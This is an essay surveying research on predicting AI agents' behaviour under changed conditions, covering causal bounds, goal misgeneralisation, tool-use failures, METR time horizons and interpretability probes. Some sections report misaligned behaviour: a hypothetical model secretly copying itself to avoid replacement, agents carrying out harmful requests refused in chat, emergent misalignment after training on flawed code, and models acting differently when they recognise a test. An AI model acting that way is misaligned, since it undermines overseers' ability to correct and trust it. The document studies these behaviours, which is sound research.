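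Knowing only part of how the environment has changed still lets us partly constrain predictions of an AI's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider moving the AI to older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1 for unknown reasons. If the AI learns this figure and then meets a patient with that blood pressure, the lower bounds on the two preference gaps are about −0.55 and −1, looser than the −0.4 and −0.8 for a drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure. The formula for the older patients isn't exact, so an agent may be more predictable than these bounds suggest.

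Even in the training environment, behaviour doesn't reveal all of an agent's beliefs. Treatment 1 fails for 40% of patients and treatment 0 works for 40%. Given only these rates, the AI could believe either that treatment 0 would have saved all the patients for whom treatment 1 failed, or that it would have saved none of them. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour can't show whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, if fairness means that a patient would have had the same result if they had belonged to another group.

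### Limited agents and mistaken goals

Bellot and colleagues allow for bounded rationality with a margin, λ (lambda). A bounded agent reliably rejects a decision only if another is better by more than λ, so the observer must show that the lowest preference gap is above λ, not just above zero. Suppose 80% of the training patients have a blood pressure of 1, which makes the lowest gap for treatment 1 equal to 0.2. The observer can rule out treatment 0 if λ is 0.1, but not if λ is 0.3.

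Under this definition, a weaker agent is harder to predict in new conditions, even if the observer knows exactly how weak it is. The margin is only one way to describe the agent's limits. A Boltzmann-rational agent always has some chance of choosing the worse option, so the observer can only put an upper limit on how often it will. With a gap of at least 0.2 and a β of 20, it would choose treatment 0 at most 1.8% of the time. An agent with a small inference budget might not follow either rule, because the size of its mistakes can depend on how hard the new situation is to reason about.

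The agent's world model may also be slightly wrong about the training environment. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the model's probabilities to differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total, the lower bounds in the medical example fell from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. They found these values by random sampling, so the true worst cases may be a little lower.

A mistaken goal limits prediction more. In training, an agent may learn a proxy, which is a goal that correlates with the intended one but differs from it. The medical AI might pursue its own measure of health instead of the hospital's test result. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, any preference gap is possible. Bellot and colleagues assume that when the hospital's test indicates health, the AI's measure does too at least 90% of the time. The lower bounds are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9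 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

These bounds are slightly better than no bounds, but this assumption alone could never rule out a treatment. The formula multiplies two numbers that are at most 1 and subtracts 1, so the result can't be positive. The assumption limits how often the AI sees illness where the test indicates health, but not how often it sees health where the test indicates illness. An observer would need to limit both kinds of disagreement before the AI's past choices could rule out anything.

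Knowing about causes can help much more. In the medical example, a patient's hidden type affects both blood pressure and recovery, so patients who naturally have a blood pressure of 1 may differ from those who have it because of a drug. If the AI and the observer both knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, they could apply the results for the first group to the second. Treatment 1 would then work for everyone and treatment 0 for half, and the observer could predict the choice with certainty. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version of this assumption, which allows for a third variable that both the AI and the observer can observe, also tightens the bounds.

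### What a robust agent has to know

An agent that does well when conditions change must know more than one that is competent only in its training environment, and this extra knowledge makes it easier to predict. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that can adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, regardless of its training or architecture.

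The medical example suggests why. If treatment 1 really is better when blood pressure is fixed at 1, an AI with model B will choose badly in that case. So an AI that chooses well under that change and many others can't have model B, or any other model whose errors would affect those choices.

An observer can predict such an agent's choice by studying the treatments instead of the AI's beliefs. The hospital can run a trial of the two treatments on patients who take the second drug, and predict that the AI will choose whichever works better. But the observer first has to know that the agent is robust, and the main evidence for this is its past success under changed conditions. The result therefore helps an observer predict an agent that has already adapted successfully to changes, but not one that nobody has tested outside its training environment.

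*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) shows that an observer can recover a world model from the choices of an agent that pursues many different goals. The recovered model is more accurate if the agent is more competent and can handle more complex goals.

Such a method can work because an agent's choice between goals depends on what it thinks is likely. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a shopping agent expects a website's payment page to work. The observer offers the agent two goals. It achieves the first if the page works at most 6 times in 10 attempts, and the second if the page works more often. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it picks the second goal but switches to the first when the limit rises to 7, it must think the chance that the page works on each attempt is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Using 100 attempts instead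 of 10 could narrow the range to about one percentage point.

The observer doesn't need access to the agent's weights for this, but does have to set the agent's goals, so just watching it isn't enough. The agent also has to plan ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can make perfect choices about immediate results without learning how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't see everything relevant and to settings that involve chance.

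A world model recovered in one environment may still not be enough to predict what the agent will do in another. Models A and B predict the same effects for both treatments in training, so an observer can't distinguish them by asking only about those treatments. The observer would have to give the AI goals that involve the second drug, and the AI would have to know what the drug does.

The claim that an agent has a world model can also mean less than it seems to. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. An observer needs to know which changes in the environment the model gets right.

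### Do language-model agents fit the theory?

Language-model agents meet some of these assumptions quite well. A user can easily make a language model aware of an intervention by describing it in the prompt, without further training. There is also evidence that such networks represent their subject matter. Bellot and colleagues cite a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves in positions that were not in its training data.

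But an agent that represents a board can still be wrong about the effects of some decisions. Bellot and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume grounding for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in the environment in question. A language model learns mostly from text, and users may then connect it to company software that its developers have never seen, so there may be no environment in which the observer can safely assume that the model's beliefs are accurate.

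The assumption that a model has a single fixed utility is also doubtful. GPT-3.5's purchases became less consistent when researchers reworded the prices, and a chatbot's goals may change with its role. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a consistency that some systems lack. Even if a model has a stable goal, an outsider usually can't see the utility it assigns to each outcome.

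Another difficulty is that a language model's context is all the text in front of it, and hardly any long text occurs twice. So q, the share of past cases with exactly the same context, is close to 0. Unless nearly all past cases already met the new conditions, L is then close to 0 and H close to 1 for every decision, and the observer can rule out almost nothing. To get useful bounds, the observer has to group similar prompts and assume that the differences between them don't matter. That assumption is risky for models that change their answers when someone reverses the order of the options.

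The theory also leaves out feedback, and Bellot and colleagues warn that their bounds may be unreliable when feedback is important. This affects any agent whose actions change what it sees next.

Some features of language models could make them easier to predict than the theory implies. Developers may train a model never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility. If the training still works in the new environment, an observer can rule out those actions without knowing anything about the model's beliefs. An observer can also ask a language model what it would do. Bellot and colleagues don't use such answers, because the model may not act as it says it would.

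Trial runs are often a better option. A hospital could write records for a thousand invented patients who all take the second drug, give them to the model and count how often it recommends each treatment. The hospital wouldn't have to work out what the model believes about blood pressure. The counts would be a good guide to the model's recommendations for real patients as long as it responds to real and invented records in the same way.

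## Which regularities have survived changed conditions?

Predictions of the direction in which an agent's behaviour will change have held up better under new conditions than predictions of its goal or of an exact rate. Bellot and colleagues' bounds show that past behaviour can guarantee little about what an agent will do in a new environment, but the agent may still behave much as it did before. Researchers have to change the conditions and observe the agent to find out, and they have done this with game-playing programs, chatbots and agents that use software tools.

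### The coin and the ring

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right, jumping over obstacles, to collect a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles skilfully. An observer who had seen only the training levels would naturally have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin. Researchers call this kind of behaviour goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but it uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

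The agent's behaviour on every training level fit both "it goes for the coin" and "it goes to the end of the level". Putting the coin in a random place in even a small share of those levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

The goal of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, was less in doubt. But the prediction that it would win, like the one about Dennett's chess machine, failed against an opponent trained purely to beat it. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues reported that their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was a poor Go player by ordinary standards. Its main trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surround and capture the ring that KataGo had formed. A strong human amateur learned the trick and beat KataGo with it unaided.

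Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024: training on positions of this kind, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs. So the law that KataGo beats weaker players failed against an unusual opponent, but the law that it misjudges rings of stones held for programs and defences that the first attackers had not encountered.

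### New names for old tools

Agents built on language models can fail after much smaller changes. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about seven billion weights to answer questions about places and do calculations by calling software tools. One version learned by imitating worked examples and another by reinforcement learning. Both succeeded almost every time in the conditions they were trained in, so an observer could have predicted their performance there very well.

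The researchers then changed the tools. They renamed some and gave others random names, so the agent could tell what they did only by reading their descriptions. In one test, they kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool. In another, a tool that had multiplied numbers by 0.5 now multiplied them by 0.1. Some tools returned an error message or nothing.

Both versions got worse, but in different ways. The one trained by imitation tended to rely on names and sequences of steps it had memorised. The one trained by reinforcement learning was better at using the descriptions but poor at recognising impossible tasks. Their success rates before the change alone gave no reason to expect different mistakes.

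Even a change of labels can break an agent's strategy. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) changed only the computers' addresses in a simulated company network. Attack strategies that depended on particular addresses failed, while agents built on pretrained language models handled the change best.

For some of these agents, a law about habits predicted behaviour better than a law about goals, which is the opposite of what Lucas's argument would lead us to expect. The habit law "it calls the tool with this name" and the goal law "it calls the tool that does this job" give the same predictions until someone changes the tool's name.

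### When the reliable tool stops working

Conditions may also change partway through a job, and the agent can then learn about the change from its own failures. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Here, a language-model agent handles 90 scheduling requests in a row and can choose among three groups of tools. The groups do the same work, but only one is reliable at any time, and the reliable group changes after turns 15, 40 and 65. The tools' descriptions don't reveal the change. Each test splits into branches so that Ye could compare an agent that met a change with one that had the same history but met none.

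A rational agent would try the other groups after a few failures and settle on the one that worked. The four models differed widely in how closely they matched this. The table shows how many turns they completed correctly after the second change, when the reliable group was either one they had used before or one that had never yet been reliable. The last two columns give Ye's measure of accuracy, first with the usual prompt and then with an added instruction to reuse the tool that last worked and to switch after a failure:

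| Model | Turns completed, earlier group | Turns completed, new group | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 99% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 74% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Accuracy is the share of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, multiplied across the changes. An agent that makes half its calls to the right group after each of two changes scores 0.25. GPT-5.5 scored low with the usual prompt because it kept calling unreliable groups alongside the reliable one. It wasted many calls but usually completed the task. An observer would need the accuracy figure to predict its costs and the completion rate to predict whether meetings got scheduled.

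DeepSeek tended to commit early to one group and stay with it, so in some runs nearly all its calls went to the reliable group and in others almost none did. Its average therefore describes neither kind of run well, but someone who had watched the first few turns of a run could have predicted much of the rest.

The added instruction describes almost exactly what a rational agent would do. It greatly changed the behaviour of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek but barely helped the other two models. A law that models adapt when told how would therefore hold only for the two more capable models in this test.

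In two other settings, computer maintenance and cloud storage, all four models did, however, respond in the same direction. They used fewer groups of tools per turn when Ye described the groups as rivals rather than as parts of one service, in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. In the storage tasks, GPT-5.5 went from using all five groups to using about one. Using fewer groups helped only when the model picked the right one, and in the storage tasks Gemini mostly picked a wrong one. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, because the tools were simulated and each combination of model and setting had only eight pairs of runs.

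### Do models act as their answers suggest?

Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than building a test of what it does. Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities from such questions, and many measures of AI safety also rely on them. These measures assume that a model will act as its answers suggest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that this assumption is unlikely to hold when the model becomes part of an agent. Such an agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands.

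In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent in the same position might receive messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and an email that mentions a new model. It would have to notice that the email concerned its own replacement, think of copying itself on its own, and then take many steps, each depending on the result of the last. The scaffold might also give it a memory and prompt it to plan. The two cases therefore differ in what the model reads, what it can do, how long the interaction lasts and how it reasons.

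Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's most direct evidence comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also point out that if rewording a question changes a model's answer about what it would do, at least one of the answers must be wrong. They accept that the evidence is preliminary. Some of it also shows only that agents can do more than chatbots, for instance that tools help a model answer questions about dates, which tells us little about whether agents and chatbots have different values.

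Studies have mostly found a weak link between models' answers and their actions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with people's ratings of how they behaved. The average correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Raters saw stable differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' own reports of caution correlated at −0.14 with those ratings.

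*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derived its test scenarios from the same statements that the models had rated, which should have made a link between ratings and behaviour easier to find. For several traits, models that agreed more strongly with a statement generally showed less of the corresponding behaviour. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models about their habits on everyday agent tasks, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements. Their answers only partly matched what they most often did.

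*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) has the most useful comparison, because it measures how much a model's answers about itself add to what an observer could have guessed without them. As predictors of a model's behaviour, its own answers scored 0.24. Answers to the same questions about capable AI agents in general scored 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. The answers contained some information about how AI agents behave, but hardly any about the particular model that gave them. Models also gave lower figures for harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent.

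There is also evidence of a real link between what models report and what they do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, they chose between two of the tasks and then had to do the one they chose. When a model chose the same task both times it faced a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. The separate sessions are important because, as *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out, a model that answers a questionnaire and does a task in the same conversation may just be staying consistent with its earlier text.

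The questions in the motivation experiment were about the same tasks the model would choose between, while most of the other questionnaires covered broad traits or habits. I think the most likely explanation for the mixed results is that a model's answers predict its choices only when the question closely resembles the choice. If so, questionnaires would still be useful, but one about honesty in general would be of little help in predicting whether an agent will falsify a particular expense report.

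### From flawed code to bad character

Developers often train a finished model further on a narrow task, which can also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were alarming. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training examples contained the same code but the users had asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

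The team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results very surprising.

A later explanation is that the model learned a persona as well as a skill, and researchers have linked this change to features of the model's internal activity. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, but someone who gives a teacher flawed code on request probably isn't. This resembles Bigelow and colleagues' law, in which examples in a prompt raise the odds that a model will take on a persona. Here the examples come during training, so the change lasts.

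An explanation devised after the fact should be tested on new predictions, and this one has had some success. It implies that training prompts which openly request the bad behaviour should limit the damage, because obeying such a request reveals little about character. Several teams confirmed this in 2025, although the security class example had already suggested it. A bolder test used the Terminator, a robot that hunts people in the first film, set in 1984, and protects them in the sequel. Betley and colleagues trained a model only on the good robot's goals. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the first film's murderous goals.

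These predictions are about direction, and an observer can't use the persona account to predict which character a set of examples will bring out, or how often. The effect of the flawed code was also much weaker in some models than in GPT-4o. A character may also depend on the setting. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model standard training on human preferences. It then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, so an observer who had seen only the chats would have concluded that the training had worked.

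### When a model recognises a test

Trial runs on invented patients can mislead a hospital if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real, but only 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will delete files in 2.8% of tests and about 9.6% of real tasks. Running more tests would estimate the 2.8% more precisely, but that figure would still understate the rate in real tasks.

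The tests would be accurate, however, if the agent were equally suspicious of real tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. A request to handle something very dangerous may look like a test wherever it appears. If the agent suspects 80% of such requests in real use as well as in tests, it will delete files in 2.8% of cases in both settings. The tests become inaccurate when they contain clues that real tasks lack, such as an obviously fake company.

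The evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), experiments that altered models' awareness of being tested have changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. So an observer can't assume that a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test.

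Most published measurements count how often a model writes that it might be in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models did this extremely rarely when tested for exploiting loopholes in their instructions. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested. The rate depends heavily on the model and the test, so a single figure for language models in general would mean little.

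A comparison with ordinary use is more informative than the rate alone. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) used another language model to look for such remarks by the model Beam in safety tests and in ordinary use. Beam made them about as often in both, except in a test of attempts to bypass its safety training. This is mildly reassuring, but the report acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without saying so.

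### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a task an agent can handle. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%.

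The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple law for these results. For each minute that a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of failing, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. With a 50% horizon of h, its chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

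An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This pattern would make sense if a task consisted of many steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Setting the success rate S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322h, where h is the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the law implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which was close enough given the noise in the data.

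The law was much less accurate for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR gave the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on its original set of tasks. From that horizon, the law implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

### How much of the gap comes from the curve?

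Neither of METR's figures is a direct count of successes. Both come from a curve of the form

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>]

where a larger β makes success fall more steeply as tasks get longer. A run of failures at one length can move the whole curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, although its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down at shorter lengths too.

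But the shape of the curve alone can't explain the gap for Opus 4.5. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon is 4<sup>−1/β</sup> times the 50% horizon. If an agent failed at a constant rate, its success would fall at least as steeply at every length as a curve with β = 1. With enough data, METR's method would therefore give it an 80% horizon of at least a quarter of its 50% horizon, or at least 72 minutes for Opus 4.5. The published figures imply a β of about 0.58, which is below 1.

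Correcting an error in METR's fitting doesn't eliminate the gap either. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If it lowered Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by the full 20% and left its 80% horizon unchanged, Ord's law would still imply an 80% horizon of 74 minutes.

Chance may explain more of it, because the original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer. With that set, the upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 4.4 times the best estimate. METR (2026) later enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, which reduced the ratio to 2.3. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

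Newer fits suggest that Opus 4.5 isn't an isolated case. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's type of curve to ten leading models on the enlarged set. For nine of them, the fits put the 80% horizon at no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, compared with the 0.32 that the law predicts. The law had done better with some leading models on the original set, where Zhao's estimates imply fairly close ratios of 0.27 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5.

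### A better law, or a mixture of tasks?

Hamilton (2026) replaced Ord's formula with a more flexible one, the Weibull curve. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2<sup>−(t/h)<sup>κ</sup></sup>

If κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's law. If κ is below 1, success falls more slowly on long tasks than Ord's law predicts, and faster on short ones. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model tested, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. These values give very different predictions for Opus 4.5:

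| κ | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 0.32 | 93 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 82 minutes |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 44 minutes |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.05 | 14 minutes |

These results persuaded Ord to withdraw his law in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had expected Opus 4.5's κ to be closer to the human value, which would have explained its short 80% horizon, and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for the other models.

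The new formula isn't clearly right either. Hamilton found that it fitted seven models better than METR's curve did and seven others worse. The two curves are almost the same near the 50% point, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's, so a company that needs an agent to succeed 99 times out of 100 can't get a reliable forecast from either.

Ord also concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. This doesn't follow from the curves, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and eight hours on easy ones, and that both kinds are equally common at every length. Its overall 50% horizon is about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32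 expected from a single constant rate. The failure rate seems to fall only because most of the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Zhao's solution is to run the agent on each task more than once. If the failure rate is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed twice at a 90-minute task as once at an equally difficult 180-minute task (39% in the example). If a task's total risk of failure grows as t<sup>k</sup>, the chance of two successes at length t equals the chance of one success at length 2<sup>1/k</sup>t. The multiple 2<sup>1/k</sup> is 2 if the failure rate is constant, more than 2 if it falls during a task, and less than 2 if it rises.

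On the enlarged set, the typical multiple was about 1.6, and Zhao found no good evidence that the rate falls for any model. For the five leading models on the original set, the evidence suggested a rising rate. But the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. It was much weaker on tasks that people had actually done, while on tasks with estimated times the typical multiple was almost exactly 2. Zhao's method also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, and that repeated runs don't fail together for a shared reason, such as a server fault. Even a rising rate might mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. To settle the question, researchers would have to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

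The constant rate has failed as a general law, and nobody yet knows what should replace it. But agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, and this cruder regularity has held through both METR's change of tasks and several generations of models.

### What the survivors share

Many of the laws that failed came from conditions in which two things always went together. The coin was always at the end of the level, and a tool's name always went with the same function. In METR's data, a task's length is hard to separate from its difficulty. A law based on either one of the two fits the original data, and an observer can tell which one matters only by varying them separately. Most of the regularities that survived had been tested this way. For example, Ye changed only the descriptions of the tools and got the same effect in two kinds of work.

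The regularities that survived also predict less. They predict that models will use fewer tools when the tools look like rivals, or that longer tasks will go worse, but not by how much, because the exact figures varied too much from one model to the next.

Agents' limits seem to have persisted under changed conditions more reliably than their goals. KataGo kept misjudging rings of stones despite attempts to fix the weakness, while the CoinRun agent stopped appearing to seek the coin as soon as the coin was moved. That agent did keep a stable tendency in the new levels, which was to run to the end, but the observer had mistaken it for seeking the coin.

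We can't estimate from these cases what share of behavioural laws would survive a change, because researchers look for striking failures. They are unlikely to write a paper about a shopping agent that still finds cheap tickets after a website changes its layout.

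## What does access to the weights add?

Access to an agent's weights can reveal differences that its past behaviour doesn't show, but there is little evidence so far that it leads to better predictions than simpler methods. On its training levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted two goals equally well. Before anyone moved the coin, someone with the weights could have checked whether the network's internal activity tracked it at all. An observer with more access than just the outputs, but without the weights, can sometimes see the probability a model assigns to any action, including actions it didn't take. These probabilities are enough for some predictions that use neither a psychological law nor an account of how the network works.

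### Placing agents on a map

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) starts with recordings of everything agents saw and did while working. At each step, it gives another model the history so far and calculates the probability that model assigns to the recorded next action. The model never has to act itself. The method then takes the logarithms of these probabilities and subtracts the model's own average, which removes its general level of confidence. The resulting numbers are the model's coordinates on the map.

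Suppose a recording contains three actions, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In base-2 logarithms these are −1, −2 and −3, and subtracting their average gives the model's coordinates, 1, 0 and −1. A less confident model that gives 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 has the same coordinates. A model that gives 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 has coordinates of −1, 0 and 1, so it is some distance from the other two.

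The researchers checked whether models near each other on the map behave alike by running eight models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and measuring how much the probabilities of their whole runs differed. The map ranked the 28 pairs of models in almost the same order as these measurements did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but its estimates of the differences were typically 7.5 times too large. The map can therefore show which agents are most alike, but not how much they differ.

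They then placed 100 open-weight models on a map, using 500 ALFWorld recordings made by two of the models. They predicted each model's success rate from the results of the other 99, either by looking at its nearest neighbours or by fitting a regression to the coordinates. For comparison, they also made predictions from the number of weights alone. The table shows how well the predicted success rates correlated with the real ones:

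| Tasks | Number of weights | Nearest neighbours | Regression on coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Small web tasks (MiniWoB++) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The map was most useful for the kind of task in the recordings, and for web tasks it was worse than simply counting the weights.

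Success rates don't show how an agent does a task, so the researchers also compared sequences of actions. On the household tasks, a model's actions were 0.88 standard deviations more similar to those of its five nearest neighbours on the map than to those of other models. The figure was 0.40 for the five models closest in size and 0.65 for the five with the closest success rates. For map neighbours from a different family of models, it was still 0.60, so the similarity isn't only because models from the same developer behave alike. On the other kinds of task, neighbours on the map acted about as similarly as models with matching success rates.

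The map can also help roughly predict the effect of changing an agent's scaffold. The researchers measured how far a model moved on the map when they let it reason in writing before acting, and when they let it look up relevant past steps. Adding the two movements gave a good estimate of where the model would be with both changes. For pairs of changes, this method worked well in customer-service tasks but was less accurate in household ones.

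This method requires the probability of every recorded action, which many companies don't provide for their models, so the researchers could only use models with open weights. Its mathematical guarantee also covers only agents that are nearly identical. An agent that makes an unusual choice may reach a situation that isn't in any of the recordings, and the map can't show how it will behave there.

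### What does a law offer that the map doesn't?

The map predicts an agent from the records of similar cases, much as an insurer predicts a driver. It doesn't include goals, beliefs or limits, so it avoids the problem of telling an agent's goals from its limits. The map may be enough for an observer who only wants to know which of 100 models will do best at household tasks.

But suppose a user who has always asked the shopping agent for the cheapest ticket now asks for the fastest journey. If an observer's law is that the agent looks for what the user wants but stops at the first good option, the observer can predict that it will buy the first reasonably fast ticket. The observer can also use the law to predict what would change the agent's choice, such as putting a faster train at the top of the list. The map is a poor guide unless the recordings include requests for fast journeys or someone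 has already tested similar agents on such requests. The law's predictions may be wrong, but the observer can make them before anyone has collected data on the new request.

The two approaches can complement each other. If two agents seem to follow the same law but are far apart on the map, an observer has reason to test whether the law describes both.

### Four ways to look inside

Researchers who have the weights can record a network's internal activity and change it. Four of their main methods are:

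- A linear probe multiplies each number in the network's activity by a fixed amount and adds up the results, to detect something such as a harmful request. Researchers fit it to examples that people have labelled.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the first one's activity as a combination of a few "features", chosen from thousands or millions. It needs no labels. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.
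- Circuit tracing finds the parts of the network that a behaviour depends on. Researchers block one connection at a time and measure how much the output changes.
- Causal abstraction tests whether a simple description of a process matches what happens inside the network. If a shopping agent really reads the prices and picks the lowest, then replacing its internal representation of one price with a lower one should change its choice in the way the description predicts.

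Researchers can use causal abstraction to test compatibilism about levels on a particular network, by looking inside the network for the things that a higher-level description mentions.

All four methods can mislead. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that early probes often seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, because researchers hadn't used proper controls. A probe can also detect information that the network has but never uses. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes.

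### Probes on unfamiliar requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion weights. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 requests, some of which used jailbreaks to get around the model's safety training. They tested the detectors on different collections of requests and on new jailbreaks. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as one that asked the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

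On the new requests, the linear probe was almost perfect, with a 99.9% chance of scoring a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to do better, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. But detectors that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples properly, and those that used about 20 did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones.

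This is good evidence that a simple reading of internal activity can keep working under a distribution shift. But the probe detected what the user wanted rather than what the model would do, since a harmful request counted as harmful whether or not the model went along with it. The experiment also compared different ways of reading the model's activity, so it doesn't show whether the probe did better than someone who just read the request.

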